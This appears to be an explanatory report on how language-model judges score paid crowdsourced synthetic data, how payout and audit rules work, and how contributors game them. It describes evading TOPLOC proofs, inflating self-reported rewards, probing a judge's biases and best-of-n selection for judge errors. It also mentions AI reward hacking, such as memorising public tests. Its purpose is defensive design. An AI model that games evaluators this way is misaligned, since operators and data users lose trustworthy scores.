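# LLM validators for crowdsourced synthetic data: how they score, how contributors game them, and how reliable they are

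## How a submission is scored and paid

Crowdsourced synthetic data is text, code, labels or dialogue that outside contributors generate with language models and submit for payment. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, produces text in response to a written prompt. Companies and open research projects want this data to train new models and test existing ones. Because the data is cheap to generate, a project that pays for it can receive far more than its staff could read, so some projects use another language model to read and score the submissions. The score determines whether a contributor is paid and, in many designs, how much.

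Four parties take part. The contributor, called a "miner" on some networks, is the person or program that submits data. The operator wants the data and sets the rules for scoring and payment. The validator scores the submissions, and an LLM validator does so with a large language model (LLM). The data user trains or tests a model on the submissions that pass. One organisation can hold several of these roles. An LLM validator has an account and perhaps an income, and the tool it uses for scoring is called the LLM judge, which consists of the language model and the prompt that instructs it.

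Bittensor is a blockchain network that hosts many markets for digital work. According to its official guide, *Understanding Incentive Mechanisms*, each market's creator is responsible for the task and the scoring model. Validators score the miners and periodically send the blockchain a weight for each one. The network combines these weights, taking account of each validator's stake (the tokens behind its account), and pays out tokens at regular intervals. Taostats' *Distribution of alpha_out to participants* gives the split as 41% for miners, 41% for validators and 18% for the market's owner.

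### One submission from task to payment

*INTELLECT-2*, by Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, documents the whole process from submission to payment for a project of Prime Intellect, a company that coordinates computing power from outside contributors. Contributors' machines generated reasoning traces, which are written-out solutions to mathematics and coding problems, and the project trained a model on them.

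A contributor registers a machine on a public ledger, a validator checks the hardware, and the company's server sends an invitation and a task. A number computed from the machine's address, the current training step and the count of its earlier submissions determines which problems the machine draws, so contributors cannot pick easy ones. The machine generates its solutions, uploads the file and records the upload on the ledger. A validator then repeats the draw to confirm that the file answers the right problems, checks the format, and tests whether the prescribed model produced the text. Accepted files are used for training. If a file is rejected, the machine is "slashed" (penalized financially) and expelled from the pool.

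The validator can save money by opening only a random sample of files. Contributors who can't tell which files it will open have a reason to be honest on all of them. A weaker part of the design was that contributors' machines ran the tests on the generated code and reported the rewards themselves. One of the validator's checks was whether the reported rewards fell within fixed bounds. That check alone would catch a reward of 50, but not a reward of 1 reported in place of a 0.

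### Why a language model does the grading

For some tasks, a short program can check whether a submission is right. It can run code against unit tests, which compare actual with expected output, or compare a number with the known answer. No such program exists for an essay or a dialogue, and fixed rules can fail even on integers, which are among the easiest answers to check. *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a benchmark of exam questions, includes 227 questions whose correct answer is an integer. Fixed rules could extract a final answer from only 74.1% of about 95,000 model responses to these questions, because models phrase and format their answers in so many ways. *KCSAT-ML* instead gave a language model the correct answer and asked it only whether the response was correct. Where the rules did extract an answer, the language model agreed with the rule-based result 99.31% of the time.

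Human review is slow and expensive. *Metric Match* (2026) cites rates of up to $500 an hour for labelling by expert oncologists. In *GDPval* (2025), a test of models on professional work, experts needed over an hour on average to compare deliverables for one task. In *PaperBench* (2025), Starace, Jaffe and colleagues had AI agents try to reproduce published machine-learning research. An expert took tens of hours to grade attempts at a single paper. The team's LLM judge graded a submission for about $66.

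Short texts cost far less to score. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that the language models it compared cost between $0.37 and $4.11 per 1,000 pairs of a text and a criterion. At these prices, an operator can score every submission with a model and reserve human experts for an audit, a more expensive but more trustworthy check of a sample.

### Judge formats

The simplest format is a score for one item. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a sample prompt that has the model rate a response for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, write out its reasoning, and end with an integer from 1 to 10. The operator can use this score to pay for an item as soon as it arrives. But the scale has no fixed anchor, so the same text may get a 7 from one model and an 8 from another.

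Instead of scoring each item on a scale, a judge can compare two items and name the better one. The operator then turns wins into a score, for instance by counting the share of comparisons that an item wins. The order of presentation can sway the verdict, so Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, ran each comparison twice with the items swapped and counted contradictory verdicts as a tie. Comparing each of 1,000 submissions with every other takes 499,500 comparisons, and swapping the order doubles that number. Comparisons also only rank items, so the best item in a worthless batch still wins, even if the operator would rather pay nothing for that batch. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) makes the related point that single-item scoring matters most where an application needs calibrated absolute judgments.

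A rubric breaks the judgment into separate criteria, each of which the judge marks as met or unmet. As Pombal and colleagues note, this removes both the ordering problem and the need for a numeric scale. Criteria can be weighted, so if three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2 and a submission meets the first and the last, it scores 70%. Starace and colleagues built much larger, tree-shaped rubrics. The judge marks only the narrowest requirements at the tips, 8,316 of them across 20 research papers, and each higher node's score is the weighted average of the nodes beneath it. They also hid the rubrics from the agents being graded so that the agents could not fit their work to the criteria. Each rubric took several weeks to write and required help from one of the paper's original authors.

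When grading against a reference answer, the judge compares the submission with a trusted solution. This format suits factual questions on which the judge's own knowledge may be unreliable. It also combines easily with the other formats. The judges in *RealMath-Eval*, for example, score a student's solution with both a rubric and a reference answer. But the operator must already have the answer, and no trusted answer exists for new questions that contributors invent.

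### Payout rules

A payout rule is the formula that turns scores into money, tokens or prizes. Four are common enough to need names.

- **Threshold:** every submission at or above a cut earns the same fee, and the rest earn nothing.
- **Proportional:** a fixed pot goes out in proportion to scores, so a contributor receives its own score divided by the sum of all scores.
- **Softmax:** each score x first becomes a weight, exp(x/T), and the pot goes out in proportion to the weights. The temperature T sets the steepness. A low temperature turns small gaps between scores into large gaps in pay.
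- **Winner takes most:** the top scorer receives the bulk of the pot and the others share what remains.

Economists studied the same formulas long before they were used to pay for synthetic data. *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (Hirshleifer, 1989) compares two ways of dividing a prize among rivals in lawsuits, lobbying or war. The ratio form gives each rival a share proportional to its effort raised to a power m. This is proportional pay when m = 1 and approaches winner-take-all as m grows without limit. The difference form makes each share proportional to exp(kC), where C is effort, which is the softmax with k in place of 1/T. When the formulas are used to pay for synthetic data, a judge's score replaces effort.

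Softmax shares depend only on the gaps between scores, so an LLM judge that scores every contributor a full point too high doesn't change anyone's share. But if the judge is too generous to one contributor's writing style, it can raise that contributor's share a lot.

Suppose three contributors score 7.0, 7.2 and 7.4 out of 10, and the first then finds a way to reach 7.8 while the other scores stay the same. In the softmax rows below, x is the score divided by 10.

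| Payout rule | First contributor at 7.0 | First contributor at 7.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold at 7.5 | no fee | full fee |
| Proportional | 32.4% of the pot | 34.8% |
| Softmax, temperature 0.1 | 26.9% | 45.1% |
| Softmax, temperature 0.05 | 21.2% | 57.1% |
| Winner takes most (80% to the top, the rest split equally) | 10% | 80% |

In the third row, dividing score/10 by 0.1 gives back the original score, so the weights are exp(7.0), exp(7.2) and exp(7.4), a ratio of 1 to 1.22 to 1.49. The first contributor's share is 1/3.71, or 26.9%. If its score rises to 7.8, its weight becomes 2.23 on the same scale and its share 2.23/4.94, or 45.1%. The increase comes out of the other two contributors' shares. The contributor at 7.4 drops from 40.2% of the pot to 30.2%, though its work and score have not changed.

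The payment is the same whether the extra 0.8 reflects better data or a judge's bias toward confident prose. If it is an error, it is worth 2.4 percentage points of the pot under proportional pay and 18.1 under softmax at temperature 0.1, about seven and a half times as much. Steeper rules reward small judge errors more, so they also give contributors more reason to look for them. Looking for such errors is a form of gaming, which here means raising one's score without raising the value of the data.

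Real judges can be coarser than the one in the example. If the prompt asks for a whole number from 1 to 10, a score such as 7.2 can only come from averaging scores across several runs or items. On a single run, the smallest possible error is a full point, and under this softmax an extra point multiplies a contributor's weight by 2.7.

Operators have reasons for accepting the risk. Under proportional pay, a contributor who scores 5 earns five sevenths of what one who scores 7 earns. If the better work takes twice the effort, the careless contributor earns more per unit of effort. Under a threshold, contributors have no reason to improve once they pass it. Bittensor warns designers about a similar problem: a score with an upper limit may leave miners without a motive to get better. At the opposite extreme, *Crowd-SFT* (2025), a scheme for crowdsourcing the fine-tuning of language models, used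 a winner-takes-most rule. Its designers expected that with more users the rule might become less fair and weaken the incentive to contribute. This is a forecast, since their tests assumed honest participants and involved no human contributors.

Synth, a Bittensor market that pays for synthetic price data, uses a softmax rule to set payouts. Miners submit 1,000 simulated paths for the price of bitcoin and other assets over the next day. Validators wait for the real prices and measure how far the simulated distribution missed them. A miner's weight is exp(−0.1 × L), where L is its average error over up to ten days, so a miner whose average is 10 units lower than a rival's earns 2.7 times as much. Synth doesn't use a language model as a judge, so its results are evidence only about the payout rule. Mode's *Miners Performance Commentary #3*, a note from the operator's side, lists a change in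 the softmax parameter among the causes of shifts in the miners' standings. It also lists a volatile week for bitcoin, which makes the parameter's effect hard to isolate.

Payment could instead depend on how the data affect a model trained on them, which is closer to what the data user wants but much more expensive to measure.

### SYNTHETIC-1 and SYNTHETIC-2

Prime Intellect's SYNTHETIC-1 is a large project that divides grading between ordinary programs and an LLM judge. *SYNTHETIC-1* (2025) announced at launch that contributors would run DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model, on about 1.4 million tasks. *SYNTHETIC-1 Release* (2025), published two weeks later, reports the results and the cuts for the curated training set.

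| Task group | Tasks | Check | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 777,000 | symbolic comparison with the known answer | correct |
| Algorithmic coding | 144,000 | unit tests | 90% of tests |
| Predicting a program's output | 61,000 | exact match with the real output | correct |
| Software engineering | 70,000 | LLM judge with a reference | 90 out of 100 |
| Open-ended science and technology questions | 313,000 | LLM judge with a reference | 90 out of 100 |

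Programs thus scored 72% of the tasks and the LLM judge scored 28%. The judge's share would have been larger if Prime Intellect had not adapted the tasks to fit the checks. It used language models to remove mathematics questions that asked for proofs and to rewrite multiple-choice questions to have free-form answers. It also removed questions that asked for opinions from the open-ended set, which came from the StackExchange forums.

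The judge's score can be no better than the reference it compares against. For software engineering, the reference was the state of a file after a real programmer's change on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A language model had written the instruction by working backwards from that change, and a very different edit might satisfy it equally well. For the open-ended questions, the reference was the answer with the most votes, which measure what readers liked. A judge that follows such references could mark down a correct response for differing from the reference, or pass one that repeats a popular mistake.

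SYNTHETIC-1 collected two million responses and kept about 900,000 for the curated set. On the judged tasks, a score threshold determined which responses entered the dataset. Contributors supplied computing power, and Prime Intellect's announcements don't describe any payment based on judge scores. The project is therefore good evidence of how to build the scoring part of such a system, but it doesn't show how contributors behave when their income depends on the score.

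SYNTHETIC-2 opened the work to anyone with a suitable graphics processor (GPU). Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2* (2025) describes more than 20 kinds of reasoning task that a program can check, from puzzles to precisely formatted output. To keep the training data from becoming too narrow, the project also included tasks that only a reward model (a model trained to score responses) could assess, such as questions from Reddit and Stack Exchange. According to Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025), 1,253 GPUs joined within three days and the run yielded four million reasoning traces. The verified training set included responses that passed a pass/fail check or scored above 0.7 on a graded one. This cutoff is lower than the 0.9 threshold in SYNTHETIC-1, but the tasks and checks differ too much to compare strictness directly.

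In the coding part of INTELLECT-2, which came between the two datasets, Jaghouar and colleagues dropped graded scores and gave zero to any program that failed a test. They did this to discourage reward hacking, such as a model memorising the public test cases and passing only those.

### What TOPLOC checks

A contributor who promises to run a large model can save money by secretly running a smaller one. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes Prime Intellect's method for proving which model processed a text. The method uses the numbers that a language model computes internally just before it chooses each token (a word or word fragment). For every 32 new tokens, the contributor's software takes the 128 largest of these numbers and compresses them, as the coefficients of a polynomial, into a 258-byte proof. The validator runs the finished text through the stated model, recomputes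 the numbers and compares them with the proof. Different hardware rounds differently, so the method allows small differences up to fixed limits. Checking is much faster than generating the text because the validator can process all the tokens at once, while the contributor had to produce them one after another.

In tests by Ong and colleagues, TOPLOC caught every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms. However, they note that a contributor can get around it by generating text with a small model and then running that text through the large model to obtain genuine numbers for the proof. INTELLECT-2 countered this by checking the probability the large model assigned to each token, since text from another model contains too many improbable tokens. SYNTHETIC-2 went further by making the random sampling of tokens reproducible, so the validator can retrace the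 choices. Subtle changes, such as a slight rewording of the prompt, remain hard to detect.

Prime Intellect reports that checking a proof in SYNTHETIC-2 took on average a twenty-fifth of the resources needed to redo the work. It also reports a false positive rate of 0.000925%, which is 37 penalties divided by four million. This rate counts every penalty as a mistake and does not measure how many dishonest submissions got through.

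TOPLOC checks whether a contributor ran the prescribed model on the prescribed prompt, so an honest run that produces a wrong answer still passes. In SYNTHETIC-1, the prescribed model was always DeepSeek-R1, yet more than half of the responses failed to reach the curated set. Where contributors may use any model or edit the output by hand, there is no prescribed computation to verify, and acceptance and pay depend on the score.

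## When gaming pays: what incentive theory predicts

Economists call the relation between an operator and a contributor a principal-agent problem. The operator (the principal) pays for work but cannot watch the contributor (the agent) do it, so pay can depend only on some visible sign of the work, such as a judge's score. Models of this problem show when junk earns more than honest work and what the operator could change.

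### Pay draws effort toward what the judge can measure

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied jobs with several parts, only some of which the employer can measure. One example is a proposal to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill whatever the test covered. In the model, a teacher has limited attention and puts it where it earns the most, so a higher reward for test scores takes attention away from everything else.

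The best reward for measured effort depends on how much unmeasured effort it displaces. Let B1 be the value to the employer of one more unit of measured effort, B2 the value of one more unit of unmeasured effort, and d the amount of unmeasured effort the agent drops for each extra unit of measured effort. If the agent doesn't mind risk, the best reward for a unit of measured effort is B1 − d × B2. Suppose a judge can score polish but not factual accuracy, and a unit of polish is worth 1 to the operator while a unit of accuracy is worth 3. If each unit of polish displaces a quarter-unit of accuracy, the operator should pay 0.25 for it. If it displaces half a unit, the formula gives −0.5, so any reward for polish does more harm than good.

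Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that if a job is worthless without its unmeasured part, the best contract is a fixed wage with no incentive pay. But the proof assumes that agents are willing to do some work without a bonus, which may be true of a teacher but not of a script running on rented hardware. An operator who paid a flat fee for every submission would receive the cheapest text that anyone could produce.

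Another of their results, which is easier to apply, is that an employer should group the easily measured tasks into one job and the rest into another, and attach strong incentives only to the first. An operator could pay by score for mathematics and code that a program can check, and pay vetted people a fixed rate for open-ended writing.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI agents and add a parameter, λ, for how far the agent follows the score rather than the principal's real goal. The agent gives a quality that the evaluation misses only 1 − λ of its proper weight. For example, two qualities might be equally valuable, with the judge scoring one at its full worth and missing the other. If each improves with the square root of the effort spent on it, the ideal split of effort is half and half, but the agent gives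 the unscored quality 20% of its effort at λ = 0.5 and about 1% at λ = 0.9.

Wang and Huang conclude that this distortion is inevitable whenever an evaluation covers fewer qualities than the principal cares about. However, their model treats effort on each quality as separate, so work on one never improves another.

### When real work is the best response

In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018), Kleinberg and Raghavan present a model in which one kind of effort can raise several measured features at once. In their example, an hour of studying adds 2 points to both a student's test and homework marks, while an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test alone and an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework alone. Dishonesty raises either mark faster than studying does, but matching one hour of studying on both marks takes 40 minutes of cheating and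 40 minutes of copying, or 80 minutes in total. A teacher who weights the two marks suitably can therefore get the student to spend the whole time studying.

If cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour, the same substitution would take only 48 minutes. The student would then not study at all under any grading rule that rewards higher marks.

The weights matter even in the favourable case. If marks rise in proportion to effort and the test counts for 80% of the grade, an hour of cheating adds 2.4 points to the grade and an hour of studying adds 2. For studying to add at least as much as cheating, neither mark can count for more than two thirds of the grade. Kleinberg and Raghavan also prove that a weighted sum can induce any pattern of effort that some rule can induce without penalising better marks, so in this model an operator gains nothing from a more complicated formula.

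The same test applies to a rubric. Several criteria protect the operator if each trick raises the score on only one of them. But a single language model usually scores all the criteria, and it may have a weakness that affects them all. If an hour spent on a confident tone adds 3 points to every criterion, and an hour of honest work adds at most 2, contributors can replace that hour of work with 40 minutes on tone, however the operator weights the criteria. The operator needs a check that the trick doesn't affect, such as a program or a human audit.

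### How much auditing makes honesty pay

Suppose a contributor earns 1 for every accepted item. An honest item costs 0.50 to make and passes the judge with probability 0.96, while a junk item costs 0.02 and passes with probability 0.75. The expected profit per submitted item is 0.96 − 0.50 = 0.46 for honest work and 0.75 − 0.02 = 0.73 for junk, so without audits junk pays better. The pass rates are only illustrative, since an operator has to measure the false acceptance rate for its own judge and task.

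Now the operator audits a random share, a, of the accepted items. Assume audits always catch junk and never fail honest work, and a junk item caught in an audit earns nothing. Junk then brings in 0.75 × (1 − a) − 0.02. Setting this equal to the 0.46 from honest work gives a = 0.36, so honest work pays at least as well once the operator audits 36% of accepted items. If the operator can also collect a fine of 5 for each junk item caught, junk brings in 0.75 × (1 − 6a) − 0.02, and auditing 6% is enough.

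In general, let c be the extra cost of honest work, h and j the pass rates of honest work and junk, w the pay and F the fine. The operator must audit at least

a = (c − (h − j) × w) / (j × (w + F)).

The numerator is the saving from making junk, less the pay that junk loses because the judge rejects it more often. If the judge passed less than 48% of junk, the numerator would be negative, and honest work would earn contributors more than junk even without audits. The fine appears only in the denominator, so a larger fine reduces the share of items that must be audited, which can save the operator a lot of money. If an expert check costs ten times the payment for an item, auditing 36% of items adds 3.6 times that payment to the price of each accepted item, while auditing 6% adds 0.6 times.

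This comparison is per item, so it assumes that a contributor submits the same number of items either way. But junk is 25 times cheaper to make. At the 36% audit rate, a junk item still earns 0.46, so a contributor who can submit without limit will send thousands. Preventing this takes far more auditing, enough that submitting junk loses money.

| Share of junk the judge passes | Honesty pays as well per item: no fine | Same, fine of 5 | Junk earns nothing: no fine | Same, fine of 5 |
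|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 3.3% | 96.7% | 16.1% |
| 75% | 36% | 6% | 97.3% | 16.2% |
| 90% | 46.7% | 7.8% | 97.8% | 16.3% |

Without a fine, then, an operator must either cap the number of submissions or audit nearly everything.

Imperfect audits raise the figures further. If audits catch 80% of junk and wrongly fail 5% of honest items, the 36% rises to 49% and the 6% to just over 8%. Honest contributors would also sometimes pay the fine, and some of them would leave.

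Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Proof of Sampling*, derive a condition of the same form for networks whose servers run AI models for pay. The network must recheck a server's work with a probability above C/((1 − r)(R + S)), where C is the cost of running the model, R the reward, S the penalty and r the share of the network that the server controls. The formula includes r because the network picks a second server at random to repeat the work, and the first server may control that one too. With a cost of 0.50, a reward of 1 and a penalty of 5, the threshold is 8.3% for a server acting alone and 10.4% for one that controls a fifth of the network.

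This scheme needs two honest servers to produce exactly the same output. *EigenAI* (2026), which describes a network for verifiable AI computation, reports that 10,000 runs on one type of graphics processor matched to the last bit, but runs on a different type didn't match. When outputs match, an auditor can prove fraud by repeating the computation. Two honest contributors asked to write an original dialogue will produce different ones, so an auditor checking their work has to rely on judgement.

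Auditors can also plant their own test items. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) models a company that checks a sample of a paid annotator's work and adds a bonus if the estimated quality passes a test. In ordinary statistics, the chance of a wrong verdict falls exponentially as the sample grows. Liu and colleagues find that when the annotator adjusts effort to the test, the corresponding rate is only about 1/√(n log n) for n checked items, so quadrupling the sample little more than halves it. They also conclude that a good test item must have a highly certain answer and look like the normal items, since an annotator who can recognise the tests can work carefully on those alone.

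### Collecting fines from anonymous accounts

A fine of 5 has no effect on a contributor who can abandon the account and open another. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, analysed this problem for online communities in which people can easily replace their names. Misbehaviour does not damage their reputation under a new name, because the bad record stays with the old one. Cooperation can survive if newcomers accept poor treatment until they have established themselves.

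In a data market, the dues could be an unpaid probation period. Suppose a contributor must deliver ten honest items, all audited, before a new account earns anything, and the operator closes the account of anyone caught sending junk. Each closure then costs the contributor 10 × 0.50 = 5.00 in unpaid work on a new account, the same as the fine in the example. But every honest newcomer also has to do that unpaid work once.

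A stake, or deposit, lets the operator take the fine immediately. INTELLECT-2's "slashing" was a penalty of this kind. But the deposit has to grow with the number of unsettled items. Suppose a contributor puts down one deposit of 5 and sends 100 junk items. The judge passes about 75, and at a 6% audit rate the auditor checks four or five of those. The fines would come to 22.50, but the operator can take only the 5. The contributor keeps about 63.50 after costs, compared with 46 for honest work on 100 items. The operator could instead require a deposit of 5 for every unsettled item, or hold back earnings until the audits are finished.

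Deposits also keep some honest people out. Friedman and Resnick note that entry fees let others trust newcomers but exclude those who expect to earn little. In the example, a contributor would lock up 5 to earn 0.46. EigenAI gives part of a forfeited stake to the challengers and verifiers who exposed the fraud, which is safe enough when anyone can repeat the computation. But the quality of an essay is a matter of opinion, so auditors who earned a share of each fine would have a reason to find fault.

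### Choosing the best of 100 candidates

Submitting junk is an extreme form of gaming. A contributor can also generate many ordinary candidates, score them all with the judge or a copy of it, and submit the highest-scoring one. Each item may be genuine, but the selection favours texts that the judge overrates.

Each candidate's score is S = Q + E, where Q is its true quality and E is the judge's error. If Q and E are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the score has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score averages 2.51 × √2 ≈ 3.55. Because quality and error vary equally, each accounts for half of that score on average. The submitted text is therefore, on average, about 1.77 standard deviations better than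 a typical candidate, and the judge overrates it by the same amount.

Selection does improve the data, so it isn't pure gaming, but it can displace better work. A contributor who spends the time to write one text of quality 2 gets an average score of 2 and loses to the selected text, even though that text's quality is 1.77. The size of the effect depends on how noisy the judge is. Error makes up a fifth of the apparent gain if the standard deviation of the judge's errors is half that of quality, and four fifths if it is twice that of quality.

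If quality and error each have a standard deviation of half a point on a ten-point scale, selection adds almost 0.9 points of pure error. This is slightly more than the increase that sharply raised the first contributor's share in the earlier softmax example.

### Heavy-tailed errors

With normal errors, more candidates always bring some real improvement. This can fail if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) analyze a model that keeps only items scoring above a bar, then raises the bar. They prove that if errors are independent of quality and sufficiently heavy-tailed, the average quality of the remaining items falls back to that of an item picked at random, because an enormous score is almost always due to an enormous error. They also prove that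 if the errors are light-tailed and quality has no upper limit, average quality rises without limit.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds a still worse outcome under power-law errors, where the measure can become negatively correlated with the goal. By contrast, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that choosing the best of n avoids the severe form of the failure for a broad class of reward distributions, including some heavy-tailed ones. This is because the winning reward grows only as a power of log n.

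Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two reward models and found the scores broadly consistent with light tails. They add that real errors probably aren't independent of quality, which matters as much as the tails. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) shows that even when scores are normally distributed, selecting the highest scorers can fail if the scores of wrong answers vary more than those of right ones, because wrong answers then fill the top of the ranking.

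*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on real answers, using 13 reward models and five tasks, with 32 answers to each prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of answers were better than average. The six exceptions were all in code generation. In the worst, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs gave a correct one 17 percentage points less often than choosing at random. The answers were all ordinary model outputs that nobody had written to fool the scorer. A contributor who writes for the scorer may find scoring errors that ordinary sampling would almost never reach.

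A judge that scores from 1 to 10 can't make an unlimited error, which rules out the extreme mathematical case, but it can still give a 10 to the wrong texts. If 2 candidates in every 100 deserve a 10 and get it, and another 3 get one by mistake, 60% of the tens are mistakes, and generating more candidates doesn't change that.

### Contributors' knowledge of the judge

These calculations assume that contributors know the judge or can copy it. A contributor who selects with a different model gains less. If that model is just as noisy but its errors are uncorrelated with the judge's, the best of 100 still gains 1.77 in quality but nothing from the judge's errors. If the correlation is 0.5, it also gains half of the 1.77 that the judge's errors would add if the contributor selected with the judge itself. An operator therefore has a reason to keep the judge's model and prompt secret.

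Kleinberg and Raghavan argue that secrecy favours insiders and doubt that it lasts, because people learn about a rule by watching its decisions. A paying market gives contributors many decisions to watch. A contributor who submitted each of two templates about 250 times could usually detect a difference between pass rates of 85% and 75%. In the audit example, those 500 items would cost 10 to make and earn about 400 if nobody audited them, so the experiment would be profitable. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) drops the assumption that agents fully understand the classifier and how their effort affects it. Its model fits new contributors better than those who have had months to learn from the validator's decisions.

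Some contributors also care about the quality of the data or about their reputation. That protects an operator only if careless contributors can't outproduce them. Suppose ten conscientious people submit ten items each and one careless account submits 1,000. At the pass rates above, the judge accepts 96 honest items and 750 junk ones, so 89% of the accepted data is junk.

### Intrinsic motivation

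In *Economics of Sourcing Human Data*, Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) argue that stronger external rewards can make contributions worse. They cite a classic experiment with preschool children who already liked to draw. Children who had been promised a reward later spent less of their free time drawing than children who had received a surprise reward or none, and their drawings were rated slightly lower. One explanation is that people who are paid come to see the pay as their reason for doing the task, and another is that they feel controlled. Santy and colleagues describe a cycle in which interest fades, platforms respond with more pay and tighter checks, and contributors then take shortcuts, such as handing the whole task to a language model. They contrast this with Wikipedia, where unpaid volunteers produce some of the best data available.

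They present this as a challenge to the majority view that better pay leads to more effort and better data, though they also cite several studies that support that view. The drawing experiment also differs from a data market in that it measured what children did after the rewards had stopped, whereas a market keeps paying contributors.

An anonymous market has little besides money to motivate contributors. Many of them are programs, which don't enjoy the work in the first place, and the operator can't tell these from human enthusiasts. Recognition is hard to offer because it requires a lasting identity. Santy and colleagues suggest games as an alternative, but they know of no machine-learning project that has kept one going as a source of data. They also concede that people's tastes differ, while money appeals to almost everyone.

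Their argument is stronger where known people write the prompts or correct the model's output by hand. In that case, the operator could follow Holmstrom and Milgrom and pay a fixed wage, or, as Santy and colleagues propose, recognize contributors after the work without having promised to.

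## Scoring without a known right answer: peer prediction and adversarial games

An audit works only if the auditor can recognise good work. For a subjective label or a review of a research paper, there may be no trusted answer to check against. Peer prediction doesn't require a trusted answer, because it scores each person's report by how it relates to other people's reports on the same item.

### From predicting a peer to agreeing with one

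Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced peer prediction in 2005. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the original rule. The operator uses one person's report to calculate the probability of each report a peer could give. The person's score is the logarithm of the probability calculated for the report the peer actually gave.

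Suppose half of all restaurants are good, and two people who visit the same one agree 80% of the time. When someone reports "good", the operator expects a peer to say "good" with probability 0.8. The reporter scores ln 0.8 = −0.22 if the peer does and ln 0.2 = −1.61 if not. An honest visitor averages −0.50, and someone who reports without visiting averages −0.92. The operator can scale these numbers and add a constant so that the difference in pay covers the cost of a visit.

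Honesty is then an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by being the only one to depart from it. But there are other equilibria, including one where everybody reports "good" without visiting and scores −0.22, which is higher than what honest visitors get. The operator also has to know the 80% figure in advance.

The correlated agreement rule, which Shnayder, Agarwal, Frongillo and Parkes published in 2016, removes both problems by using many questions at once. As Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, a worker answering yes/no questions earns one point for giving the same answer as a peer to the same question, and loses one point if that answer matches the peer's answer to a different question. The penalty removes the reward for always giving the popular answer. If 5% of messages are toxic, two workers who label everything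 "not toxic" earn a point for agreeing on each question but lose a point because their answers to different questions also match, so they score zero.

With more than two possible answers, the rule counts answers a and b as agreeing if they appear on the same question more often than they would by chance, that is, if Pr(a, b) > Pr(a) × Pr(b). The operator can estimate these probabilities from the reports themselves.

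### Workers who copy the same model

On yes/no questions where each answer is equally common, honest workers might agree 80% of the time on the same question and 50% of the time across different questions, for an average score of 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Workers who all copy the same language model always agree on the same question and still agree half the time across questions, so they average 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The rule therefore pays them more than it pays honest workers.

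A single copier may score lower than honest workers. Suppose the model's answers match an honest worker's 70% of the time. A copier among honest workers then scores 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, while they score 0.3. If a share s of the crowd copies, an honest worker averages 0.3 − 0.1s and a copier averages 0.2 + 0.3s. Copying therefore scores higher once more than a quarter of the crowd does it, even before counting the effort it saves.

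### Conditioning on the model's own answer

Zhang and colleagues' repair is to have the operator put the same questions to a language model and group them by its answer. The operator then applies correlated agreement within each group. For worker i, peer j and model answer k, the score is

T(i's answer to q, j's answer to q, k) − T(i's answer to q, j's answer to q′, k),

where q and q′ are two questions to which the model answered k. T is 1 if the two answers go together more often than chance among such questions, and 0 otherwise. A worker's final score is an average over many such pairs, weighted by how often the model gives each answer.

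A worker who submits exactly the answers given by the operator's model now scores zero, because within a group such workers agree as often on different questions as on the same question. Honest workers can still score above zero because they tend to notice the same model errors.

In the example, 80% agreement between honest workers means each is right about 89% of the time, if their mistakes are independent. If the model's mistakes are also independent of theirs and the model is right with probability m, an honest worker's score is 1.2 × m × (1 − m). This is 0.3 for a model that guesses at random, 0.192 for one that is right 80% of the time and 0.108 for one that is right 90% of the time. If the model is always right, honest workers score zero as well.

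Up to a constant factor, the expected honest score equals a measure of the information that two workers share beyond the model's answer Z:

I(Xi; Xj | Z) = Σz Pr(z) Σa,b |Pr(a, b | z) − Pr(a | z) × Pr(b | z)|.

Here Xi and Xj are the answers the workers reach by honest effort. The expression is zero if one worker's answer gives no further information about the other's once the model's answer is known.

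Zhang and colleagues prove a guarantee against every strategy, including blends of a worker's own judgment with a model's. It requires the operator's sample to account for nearly everything that the workers' model answers have in common with each other and with the truth. If small dependences remain, cheating can gain at most (ε + εi + εj) × n² + (εi + εj) × n³. Here n is the number of possible answers, ε is the dependence left between two workers' model answers, and εi and εj are the dependences left between each of those answers and the truth. With two possible answers and each dependence at 0.01, the bound is 0.28, nearly the 0.3 that an honest worker earned under the plain rule.

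A weaker condition is enough against naive strategies, in which a worker answers some questions honestly and copies or guesses on the rest. Conditional on the operator's sample, two honest workers' answers must share more information than two copiers' answers do, and more than a copier's answers share with an honest worker's.

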